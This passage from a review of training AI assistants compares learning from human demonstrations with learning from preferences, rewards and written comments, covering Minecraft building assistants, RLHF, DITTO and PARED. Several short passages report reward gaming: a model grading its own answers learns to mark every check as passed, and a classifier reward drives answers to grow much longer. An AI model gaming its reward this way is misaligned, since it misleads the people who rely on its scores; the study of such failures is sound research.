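The auxiliary tasks, which used no reward, produced the largest single gain. One trained the network to predict whether an image and an instruction came from the same game, and the other trained it to identify the coloured objects in view, using answers from the simulator.

Adversarial imitation added practice in which one agent acted as setter and made up instructions, another acted as solver, and a classifier rewarded the solver for looking like a human solver. Early in training, the artificial setter often asked for impossible things. In the last version, half of the solver's practice sessions therefore recreated a recorded game and replayed the human setter's actions. The resulting agent also did well in live games with people, succeeding 59% of the time. Differences of ten percentage points between versions call for some caution, however, because the team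 trained each version only twice and picked the better run.

All four agents learned from the same recordings, so the comparison shows that people's demonstrations can teach more when the agent also practises for a reward. But practice could not replace copying in a simpler test, where agents had to put a named object on a bed. Those trained by adversarial imitation without behavioural cloning learned nothing. Ho and Ermon's agents had beaten behavioural cloning with this method, but they received a short list of joint positions and speeds. In the Playroom, the classifier received short films, and it could distinguish people from agents by irrelevant details of the image.

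The agents that practised got better ratings on the tasks than the agents that only copied, but they were worse at predicting what a human solver would do next. How closely an agent imitates each human action is therefore a poor measure of whether it has learned what a person wants.

The project's next version suggests that the 2020 baseline understated what copying can do. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues (2021) dropped adversarial imitation and the answers from the simulator. They kept behavioural cloning and the matching of images with instructions, redesigned the network, and recorded almost three more years of play in a larger "Playhouse". The new agent succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, about three quarters of the human rate. The live results for the old and new agents come from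 different tasks, but when both trained on the old recordings, the new agent outperformed the earlier cloning agent by 20% on average in automatic tests.

This agent could learn new commands quickly. It had never encountered the verb "to clear", as in clearing a table, but about an hour of demonstrations brought it close to its best performance. It needed less than 12 hours of demonstrations to learn to lift a new object, a drum, and name its colour. An owner might similarly teach a household robot a new chore in an hour, but only if other people had already provided years of recordings.

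### Marks for progress and mistakes

Once it had a competent agent, DeepMind could return to human judgements. Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues (2022) trained the cloning agent further with RLHF in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters watched a recording of one game and marked the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. If the setter had asked the solver to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, picking up the roll earned a positive mark and dropping it on the floor earned a negative one. Raters weren't asked to compare two games, because each game had its own rooms, conversation and tasks. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 games.

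The researchers turned each mark into a comparison between two moments in the game. A positive mark meant that the rater preferred the later moment, and a negative mark meant that the rater preferred the earlier one. A reward model learned a value U for every moment by fitting these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward for each step was the change in U, so the agent would gain nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll if each drop returned U to its earlier level.

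During reinforcement learning, the agent practised with replayed human setters and continued to learn from demonstrations. It then succeeded in 89% of live interactions, about 93% of the human rate and significantly more than the cloning agent. In an automatic test of putting one object next to another, further copying no longer improved the cloning agent, but adding RLHF roughly doubled its success rate. The RLHF agent also beat a cloning agent with more than twice as many parameters.

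These are good controls for training time and network size, but not for human effort. The marked games add up to about three and a half years of video, on top of the original demonstrations. More demonstrations had also improved the 2021 agent, but the researchers did not put the same effort into collecting more of them. The experiment therefore shows that marks can teach a copying agent something that more training on the same demonstrations can't, but not that marking games is a better use of people's time than recording more demonstrations.

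The source of the reward also mattered. Agents trained on exact, programmed rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly with people's own requests. Marks from human raters covered far more of what people asked for, but they may have a weakness because raters tend to mark what happens in the moment. The researchers warn that an agent could learn to avoid a step that usually looks like a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

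### Building a house without seeing the plan

*AssistanceZero* (2025) returned to tasks in which the assistant has to infer the human's goal from their behaviour. The task is set in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human player sees the plan of a house, while the assistant sees only what the human does. The pair gains one point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses one for each block incorrectly placed or removed.

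Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, whereas this one has about 10^400. If all were equally likely, it would take more than 1,300 yes-or-no answers to identify one. But the goals are plans of houses that people built, so the outline of a foundation reveals a lot about the rest of the house. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

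The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a program in the human's role. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so the rewards mainly taught it to stop placing them. The shared reward also depended on the human's actions, which made it harder to tell what the assistant had contributed. The best of many variants, which was rewarded only for its own blocks, built 7% of the house. The researchers call this way of rewarding the assistant potentially dangerous because it could teach an assistant to keep the human from building.

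They then developed an algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, that separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A single neural network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, known as heads:

- the policy head suggests actions for the assistant
- the value head estimates the total reward still to come
- the goal head gives the probability of each type of block at every position in the finished house
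- the human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

The program uses these outputs to search through possible futures. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that the policy head rates highly, that have led to high rewards in the search so far or that it has rarely tried. It then draws a likely human action from the human-action head, works out the new state of the house and estimates the reward from the goal head. If the goal head gives a 70% probability to a brick in a certain position, placing one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40%, it would lose 0.2 points on average. When the search reaches a new situation, the value head estimates the reward still to come. After many simulations, the program favours the action it has tried most often.

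Training adjusts the policy head to match the results of the search, and the value head to match the rewards that follow. The goal head learns from the true plan, which is available during training because the researchers chose it. The plan provides much more information than a score because, at every step, the network can learn which block belongs in each position.

When the same program played the human's role, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the program placed or removed from 200 to 158. The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during the game. A version without memory made no useful contribution.

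### A stand-in for the human player

An assistant can practise for thousands of hours only with a simulated human, and it may then adapt to the simulation's quirks. The researchers built eight simulated humans to find out which would best prepare an assistant to work with real people. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player acted as the assistant.

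Two of the models learned to build as well as possible through reinforcement learning. Three copied the recordings through behavioural cloning. The last three used piKL, which starts with a cloned model and searches for actions that earn more reward while staying close to what a person would do. The table gives results for four of the models. The prediction error is the average negative log probability that the model gave to people's actual actions when they built alone.

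| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.2 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.9 | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning, all sessions | 1.9 | 41% |
| piKL, all sessions | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models trained for reward alone were too fast and acted unlike people. The cloned models predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated and they fell behind. The piKL models came close to people on both measures.

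The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with the piKL models generally did best, and those trained with the two reward-only models did worst. The most accurate predictor of people's actions was therefore not the best training partner, which fits Milli and Dragan's finding that better predictions don't guarantee better inferences about goals. Testing an assistant with models it wasn't trained with is also an easy way to check for co-adaptation, though all the models based on recordings used recordings of the same five people.

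The piKL models plan how to finish the house but don't plan how to teach the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a much smaller building game to show how an assistant can go wrong if it assumes its partner never teaches. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to one of two shapes. After the first two blocks, shape A needs the next one at the side, while shape B can take it either at the side or on top. Suppose the person wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is only building can raise its probability for A from p to at most 2p/(1 + p). If it started at 25%, it rises only to 40%, so it still favours B and puts the last block on top. Whenever the starting probability for A is below a third, nothing she does on that turn can prevent the wrong shape.

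A robot that expects people to teach it would assume that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that move rules out A. It therefore takes a block at the side as a sign of A, and the person can get either shape whatever the robot believed at first. Milli and Dragan's warning still applies, since someone who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot may well put the next block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot gives people more control even when its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. This may be true for people who have learned how the robot interprets their moves, but it would be little help to people who are new to it.

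### The trained builder meets people

The Minecraft researchers chose the piKL model based on all 18 sessions and compared their assistant with two trained by imitation. The first, called the pretrained assistant, learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the actions of a cloned human model without seeing the plans, much as code-completion software predicts what a programmer will type. The second was the same network after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the recordings of the experienced player, with settings chosen by searching 540 combinations.

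| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Pretrained | 2% | 240 |
| SFT | 3% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

This comparison is fairly even in its use of human data, since all three assistants relied on the same 18 recordings and the same collection of houses. But SFT had only nine sessions of expert assistance to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise as much as it needed with an exact reward. AssistanceZero also had an advantage because it was tested with the same human model it had trained with.

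A study with 16 people removed that advantage. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the SFT assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for SFT and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

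Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When it had placed several blocks incorrectly, a person could break one or two and it would remove the other incorrect ones. It had learned from practice that when a person breaks a block, the blocks near it may also be wrong.

The project page for *AssistanceZero* provides the code, and at least one company, Gensyn, has built on the method. Its *Introducing BlockAssist* presents an early demo of an open-source Minecraft assistant with the same set-up. Gensyn expects the approach to scale better than RLHF because people produce the data by playing instead of labelling. That is a reason to try it, but a demo can't confirm the original study's results.

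### Guessing goals without an answer key

AssistanceZero's goal head needs the true plan for every training game. Someone who sets the table at home doesn't supply one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained language models that can read images to infer a partner's goals without any such answers. At each moment, the model lists several possible goals and gives each a probability. It earns a reward of

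Σ q × ln(L × P) − Σ q × ln q,

where q is the probability the model gives to a goal, P is how plausible the goal was beforehand, and L is how likely the partner's actions would be if that were the goal. The second sum rewards the model for keeping an open mind.

Suppose someone takes two plates from a cupboard, and the model starts with equal probabilities for two possible goals, setting a table for two and setting a table for four. Taking two plates has a likelihood of 0.4 under the first goal and 0.1 under the second. If the model then assigns the goals probabilities of 80% and 20%, it scores −1.39. Assigning 100% to the table for two would score −1.61, as would an even split. The best score comes from the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, even though the model isn't given the number of guests.

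Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a grid world, where a partner wanted to join two blocks of particular colours, and in a simulated household. Small models trained this way inferred goals more accurately and much faster than methods that calculate the probabilities at every step. They were also more useful as helpers, including in a study with people. Speed and accuracy both matter because late help is of little use and help towards the wrong goal has to be undone.

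The method still depends on a model of how people act, which is implicit in L. A planning program estimated the likelihoods in the grid world, and a language model estimated them in the household. If these estimates don't match how people act, the trained model will earn high rewards for pursuing the wrong goals.

### The missing comparison with RLHF

None of these programmes compared an assistant that learned its role by practice with one trained by RLHF for the same job. *AssistanceZero* gives three reasons for leaving out RLHF. First, RLHF normally trains a single agent, whereas this game has two players. Second, raters of language models usually compare conversations that differ only in the last answer. The equivalent here would be to compare single actions, but more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than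 a step up. Third, language models trained with SFT alone often perform nearly as well as those trained with RLHF.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because fixing the human model turns the game into a single-agent problem, which is how AssistanceZero trains. DeepMind had already avoided the second problem by letting raters choose which moments to mark, though this method needed millions of marks. The third reason is unconvincing because the assistant trained with SFT built only 3% of the house, and in the Playhouse, RLHF improved a lot on imitation alone.

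The fruit game experiment compared a trained assistant with working alone, and the Minecraft experiment compared one with both working alone and imitation. DeepMind compared two ways of training the same solver, and the better one used both demonstrations and marks. All three used scalar rewards in training. In the fruit game and Minecraft, a program with access to the goal calculated those rewards. The assistant learned from them how to interpret people, then used that to infer what people wanted from their behaviour. These results are evidence for letting an assistant watch its user at work, but they are not evidence against using scores to train it.

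A direct test could be run in Minecraft. Raters could see the plan of the house, watch recordings of the SFT assistant with a human player, and mark progress and mistakes, as in the Playhouse. The researchers could then train one assistant on those marks and another with a better human model, built from the same number of hours of human play.

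## Language models: demonstrations compared with preference and reward training

Researchers have often compared copying demonstrations with training for a reward in language models, unlike in game assistants. They usually find that copying followed by practice for a reward works better than copying alone. Much of the gain seems to come from the practice, since several methods achieve it without asking people for any new scores or comparisons.

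### How RLHF became standard

RLHF owes much of its reputation to OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments of 2022, which compared a version of GPT-3 trained by SFT alone with one trained with the full RLHF process. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers, and contractors also judged the finished models, mostly on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They liked plain GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt, then the SFT model, and they liked the RLHF model most. They preferred the largest RLHF model to plain GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt about 71% of the time.

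The contractors even preferred an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data gave similar ratings, so the model had not just learned the preferences of the people who trained it. RLHF on the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT later that year, and other developers followed.

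These results show that adding comparisons to demonstrations can help, but not that comparisons teach more than demonstrations, since the RLHF model was trained on both. Its training also used about 12 times as much computing power as the SFT model's, and involved generating its own answers, while the SFT model was trained only to imitate answers written by people.

### A thousand good answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued the opposite in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, without comparisons or rewards. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases, and those of GPT-4 in 43%. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and skills in its original training, so demonstrations only have to teach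 it which style and format to use.

The LIMA study couldn't show that 1,000 demonstrations are as effective as RLHF, because the systems it compared were built on different pretrained models. Its percentages also count ties in LIMA's favour.

Later evidence supports the claim more strongly for style than for overall quality. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's 57.9% of the time after SFT on 500 demonstrations and 79.0% after SFT on 4,000, so the first few hundred had not taught it everything useful. Developers also kept using comparisons. The tutorial that Zeng and colleagues published in October 2026 still describes training on both demonstrations and comparisons as the standard process.

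### Seven texts by one author

Even 1,000 demonstrations are far too many for someone who just wants a chatbot to write emails the way she does. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, introduced a method called DITTO that needs fewer than ten. It assumes that what she wrote herself is better than anything the model would write in her place. Each of her texts can then serve in many comparisons:

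1. The model trains briefly on her texts by SFT.
2. For each text, it writes several drafts of its own in answer to the same prompt.
3. The algorithm pairs her text with those drafts, marks hers as preferred and trains the model with DPO.
4. The updated model writes new drafts, and the process repeats.

With seven texts and ten drafts of each, one round produces 70 comparisons without anyone having to judge them. Later rounds also reuse old drafts. In each batch, 70% of the pairs set the writer's text against a current draft, 20% set it against an earlier one, and 10% pair two drafts from different rounds and treat the later one as better. That assumption can be wrong, and in one test the second round did slightly worse than the first. But by the fourth round, the win rate was 31.5% higher than after the first.

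Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on 20 writers' emails, blog posts and news articles, with seven texts from each writer. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was more like the writer's real work. DITTO and the other trained methods all used Mistral 7B, a fairly small open model. One of the other methods, SPIN, also treats demonstrations as better than the model's own answers, but its designers intended it for thousands of demonstrations.

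They then recruited 16 people, many of them PhD students used to writing prompts. Each person chose four email tasks. For two of the tasks, participants wrote two emails per task and could edit or ignore drafts from GPT-4. For the other two, they compared emails from five methods without knowing which method produced each email. The table shows how often each method won its comparisons with the others.

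| Method | 20 authors, judged by GPT-4 | User study, judged by the participants |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| SFT | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the person's texts in its prompt | 58.8% | 51.6% |
| SPIN | 56.8% | – |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote and refined | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 25.6% | 27.3% |

The user study is small, but its participants chose their own tasks and judged the emails by their own taste, whereas participants in most of the robot studies conveyed a goal that a researcher had given them. They did slightly better by showing GPT-4 four emails than by describing what they wanted, despite their experience with prompts. Preparing the examples took some effort, since they typically changed nearly half of GPT-4's draft.

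Training with DITTO on seven texts takes about 15 minutes, compared with two for SFT, and a model that has learned someone's style may forget other skills. When asked to write programs, some models replied that they had no idea how to write code. Switching off the small set of added parameters that DITTO trains solves this problem, because the original model is unchanged.

The method also depends on what the model has already learned. Shaikh and colleagues tried SFT and prompting with examples on a version of Mistral that had not been trained to follow instructions, and each won only about 10% of its comparisons with DITTO. A handful of texts can teach a capable assistant a new style, but they aren't enough to teach a model to follow instructions as well.

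### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

One of the researchers also tested demonstrations against comparisons by writing four emails for DITTO and labelling 500 pairs of drafts from Mistral. Ordinary DPO performed far worse than DITTO, even with all 500 pairs. Comparisons helped much more when the drafts came from a Mistral model already trained on the four emails by SFT, but 500 were still not enough to match DITTO.

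This is likely because all the original drafts were far from what the person wanted. If both drafts open with "I hope this message finds you well", the model can't learn from the person's choice between them that they would never write that. Comparisons alone failed in Montezuma's Revenge for a similar reason.

This is the most direct evidence here that demonstrations can teach one person's taste more efficiently, but it comes from a single person who helped develop the method. Each win rate comes from 20 pairs of outputs. The researchers didn't compare the time each kind of feedback took, though reading 1,000 drafts probably takes longer than writing four emails.

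The two methods also differed in more than the type of feedback. DITTO generated new drafts throughout training, while the model trained on comparisons used a fixed set. In a separate test with the email and blog authors, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when it generated all its drafts at the start. Some of its advantage over the 500 comparisons may therefore come from generating new drafts during training, not from the demonstrations. A fairer test would let the person compare new drafts after each round of training.

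### A reward that people can inspect

Wiliński and colleagues wanted to turn demonstrations into a reward that developers could read. Their method, PARED, is a simple form of adversarial imitation. Instead of a neural network that looks at the whole answer, its classifier sees only eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, each from 1 to 10, from a separate language model
- the share of the answer that belongs to each of five topics
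- the answer's length.

The classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's own answers using these numbers, their squares and their products, so it has 44 weights that anyone can look up. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that it is a demonstration. An answer with an 80% probability gets a reward of −0.22, and one with a 20% probability gets −1.61. The classifier keeps retraining as the policy changes, and the usual penalty limits the policy's drift.

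OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. A single policy learned to serve both audiences, with a separate classifier for each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as the judge, comparing answers to 800 new prompts with the starting model's answers. One comparison method was reinforcement learning on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The table gives win rates without ties for two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

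| Training | Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, 500 demonstrations | Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | – | – |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – | – |
| SFT, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | – | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% |

For Qwen, SFT followed by PARED did best, raising the win rate for both audiences. With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT alone did better than PARED alone. With 500, PARED alone did better, which would make sense if judging answers is easier to learn than producing them. DPO's results depended heavily on the model it started from. Without SFT first, DPO left Qwen no better than the original model, with a win rate of 46.9%.

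For Gemma, the plain scores did much better than PARED after SFT, whereas for Qwen they had made the SFT model worse. In a third experiment, with Qwen and a different set of prompts and demonstrations, PARED alone reached 71.7% and SFT followed by PARED reached 66.6%. The ranking of the methods was not the same in all three experiments.

The readable weights did help to explain one failure. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and then froze it, the SFT version of Qwen's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 (a token is a word or part of one). The weights showed that the classifier had learned to reward length, because demonstrations tended to be longer than Qwen's original answers. By the end, it scored a demonstration above one of Qwen's answers only about 8% of the time, which is over-optimisation, and the final win rate was 58.1%. Retraining the classifier during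 practice kept answers to about 650 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate in the table.

Removing length from the classifier also solved the problem. PARED without SFT then reached 84.6%, compared with 79.0% for copying. Length was one of eight features, and removing it was enough to reverse the ranking of copying and reward training.

PARED needs no new comparisons, but its reward doesn't come from demonstrations alone, because two of the eight numbers are another model's ratings. No people wrote the demonstrations or judged the results. The experiment shows that a small model can learn more from a large model's answers than it does through SFT, at least as judged by a third model.

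### Learning from both at once

In standard RLHF, demonstrations shape the starting policy, but the reward model learns only from comparisons. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) fits a single reward model to both kinds of data. Its algorithm alternates between training the policy to increase its reward and updating the reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's current answers, and preferred answers above rejected ones.

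RLHF and joint training can produce different policies from the same data. Suppose that 80 out of 100 demonstrations give answer A to a prompt and 20 give answer B, but that people chose A in only one of four comparisons. In the simplified case that Li and colleagues analyse, RLHF multiplies the odds from the two sources. The odds of A over B are 4 to 1 in the demonstrations and 1 to 3 in the comparisons, which multiply to 4 to 3, so the policy gives answer A 57% of the time. Joint training pools the demonstrations and comparisons. A is the answer in 81 of the 104 cases, so the policy gives it 78% of the time.

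Pooling demonstrations and comparisons keeps a few noisy examples of either kind from outweighing many of the other. It also gives each demonstration the same weight as each comparison unless the designer chooses otherwise. This default is questionable because a demonstration usually reveals more than a comparison.

In the experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, joint training helped most when comparisons were scarce. A separate reward model scored the finished policies. With 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, the average score was 1.17 for joint training and 0.71 for RLHF. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. However, the "demonstrations" were answers that people had preferred in an existing set of comparisons, so nobody had written them to show what a good answer looks like.

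Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its results on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness. DPO scored 63.2%, and the full joint method scored 64.8%. A simpler joint version, which fits the policy to both datasets without practice, scored 64.3%. About two thirds of the full method's 1.6-point gain over DPO therefore came from using both kinds of data, and the rest came from practice and other differences in the algorithm.

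The joint reward model's average score on a standard test for reward models rose from 71.2% to 72.6%. The improvement came almost entirely from reasoning questions, and its scores for conversation fell slightly.

### The same demonstrations, with practice

The clearest way to measure the effect of practice is to keep the demonstrations fixed and change only how the model uses them. Two methods from 2025 do this without collecting preference comparisons.

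*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives a reward from SFT itself. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability after SFT divided by its probability before. An answer that became four times as probable gets a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that became half as probable gets about −0.69. The SFT model then answers new prompts and is trained to increase this reward. In effect, this training continues the change that the demonstrations began, but on prompts they didn't cover.

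After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Mistral 7B averaged 30.0% on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, science and conversation. Practice raised this to 32.4%. Training on the same demonstrations for six passes instead of two lowered the SFT average to 24.2%, so more training alone doesn't explain the gain from practice. But the practice used prompts from another dataset, which may account for some of the improvement.

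*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) replaces the reward model with a measure of similarity to the demonstration. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and each is rewarded for being close in meaning to the demonstration, even if the wording is different. A second network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the answer's list and the demonstration's. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 21.0% of its comparisons after SFT, 26.3% after similarity training and 30.7% after both. All three versions used the same demonstrations, but similarity training needs more computing power because the model writes eight answers per prompt.

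DITTO and PARED also reuse the demonstrations from SFT for practice, and they usually improved on SFT. This suggests that practice explains part of RLHF's classic advantage over SFT, though none of these experiments measured how much of InstructGPT's gain came from practice.

The effect of the feedback itself is harder to isolate. Zhang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to maximise either a reward derived from demonstrations or the score of a public reward model trained on comparisons. On a test of instruction-following, accuracy rose from 28.4% after SFT to 41.5% with the demonstration-based reward, but only to 31.1% with the public reward model. Both versions were trained to maximise a reward, so the choice of reward made the difference. However, the public reward model came from a separate project with its own data, and one trained on comparisons of this model's own answers might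 have done better.

### Does reward training generalise better?

A related dispute concerns how models perform when the task changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to copy demonstrations did well on familiar tasks but often failed when the rules or images changed, while reward-trained models performed better. Similarly, Huan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved other skills, whereas SFT on mathematics often harmed skills unrelated to reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which they linked to reinforcement learning's tendency to stay closer to the starting model.

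Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the demonstrations instead. They repeated the earlier kind of experiment with a card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban demonstration called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When new instructions called them 1 to 4, a Qwen model trained by SFT solved no puzzles.

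To find out why, Lin and colleagues gave the model the new instructions but scored its answers by the old names. It solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still play but was ignoring the instructions, because they had never changed during training. Using random words for the moves in each demonstration fixed this.

The remedy for harder puzzles was instead to use demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning as well as the answer. The table shows the share of Sokoban puzzles the Qwen model solved.

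| Training | Original puzzles | Moves renamed 1 to 4 | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, with varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, with varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Results in the card game were similar, except when a Llama model had to combine five cards instead of four. In that case, the reward-trained version solved 37% of the problems and the best SFT version solved 23%.

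A failure to generalise can come from narrow data, so researchers who compare the two methods should vary the instructions before they blame SFT. But the reasoning demonstrations came from another model that had already learned each task by reinforcement learning. That model made 16 attempts at each problem, and Lin and colleagues kept only the correct ones. Reward training had produced the skill that SFT passed on. The experiment makes a strong case for copying a good expert when one exists, but it doesn't show how to do without reward training when there isn't one.

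The 2026 results from Wiliński and colleagues don't settle the dispute either. They tested only on new prompts, and whether SFT or PARED alone did better depended on the amount of data, the choice of prompts and whether the classifier had access to length.

### Checkable answers and human preferences

Both sides of this dispute rely mainly on tasks with answers that a program can check. In Sokoban, a program can check whether each box is on its target, so the reward stays equally reliable however long a policy trains on it. A reward for writing a good email is only an estimate, and success at Sokoban is little evidence of whether such a reward will stay reliable during training.

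The ranking of training methods can depend on the skill tested, and the same training can improve open-ended answers while lowering mathematics scores. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used a different set of demonstrations, the Qwen model solved 25.0% of a set of mathematics problems before any fine-tuning. It solved 20.0% after SFT, about 24% to 25% after similarity training alone, and 17% to 18% after both, although using both had given the best result for open-ended answers. In programming, unlike in mathematics, SFT beat similarity training alone.

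Scores for open-ended answers can also be misleading. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added 9,000 GPT-4 answers to the demonstrations, practice raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.3% to 23.5%. When corrected for answer length, the win rate fell slightly, from 19.7% to 19.2%, so the model may have learned mostly to write longer answers.

Many requests fall between these two kinds of task. Someone might ask for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns such a request into a checklist, has a language model check each item and uses the share of items satisfied as the reward. An answer that meets two of the three requirements gets a reward of two thirds, so the model being trained can learn from partial success. The method raised accuracy on a test of instruction-following by up to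 11.1 percentage points.

However, the checker must remain independent. When a model simply graded its own answers during training, it learned to mark every check as passed, and its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. Dash and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model on checks with known answers and penalising it for approving too often.

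## Language models: written feedback compared with scores

A person who gives a chatbot's draft six out of ten usually knows what is wrong with it, but the score doesn't include that information. The 2026 survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* describes a choice between two answers as the "maximal compression" of written or spoken feedback. Several research groups have tried to train language models on the comments themselves. They usually report that models learn more from comments than from scores or choices alone, but in most of the experiments a program or another language model wrote the comments.

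### Four ways to use a comment

Suppose the owner of the dishwasher goes on holiday and asks a chatbot to write a note to her house-sitter, Sam. Her request includes the cat's dinner time, but the draft leaves it out and begins "Dear Sir or Madam". She types "Too formal, and you forgot to say when the cat eats."

In one method, proposed by Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, the model reads the request, the draft and the comment, and writes several new versions. An automatic method picks the best, which might begin "Hi Sam" and say that the cat eats at six. SFT then trains the model to write this version in response to the request alone, so the version serves as a demonstration that the owner didn't have to write.

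A developer can instead use the comment to update a reward model, which learns to give lower scores to replies with stiff greetings or missing facts. The developer then trains the policy with this reward model, as in RLHF, so the policy still optimises a scalar reward.

A third option is to revise the prompt. A language model reads the comment and adds a line to the chatbot's standing instructions, such as "Keep household notes informal and include feeding times". The chatbot's parameters stay the same, but its input includes the new line whenever it writes.

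In self-distillation, the model acts as its own teacher. It rereads its original draft with the comment and recalculates the probability of each word. Without the comment, it might give "Dear" a probability of 60% as the first word and "Hi" 10%. With the comment, these might change to 15% and 60%. The training signal for each word is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, which is about −1.39 for "Dear" and 1.79 for "Hi". Training moves the model towards producing the new probabilities without the comment. Each word gets its own signal, whereas a score of six applies to the whole note.

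Some methods convert the written comment directly into a number. In *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026), a judge writes what an answer lacks, and the rating measures how similar in meaning that text is to the answer. This produced fewer ties than ordinary numerical ratings, so more pairs of answers could be used as comparisons. The extra comparisons are useful only if the small differences between ratings reflect real differences in quality.

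### Why words might need fewer examples

The main theoretical argument for written comments is that one comment can rule out many wrong answers. Suppose a good note depends on ten yes-or-no choices, and the model learns only whether all ten are right. There are 1,024 combinations, so trying them in random order would take about 512 attempts on average. If a reader lists every wrong choice, the second attempt can be right. If the reader names only one mistake at a time, the model needs at most 11 attempts.

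*Critique-GRPO* (2025) formalizes this argument and derives an exponential reduction in the number of examples needed. It assumes that a comment contains at least as much information as the reward, and that the learner can use the comment to reject wrong answers. Vague comments such as "Nice, but it could be better" don't meet either condition very well.

Some of the benefit of written feedback may come from locating the mistake, which scores can also do. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, scoring each step of a solution teaches a model much better than scoring only the final result. An experiment that compares a detailed comment with a single score therefore changes both the form of the feedback and how precisely it identifies the mistake.

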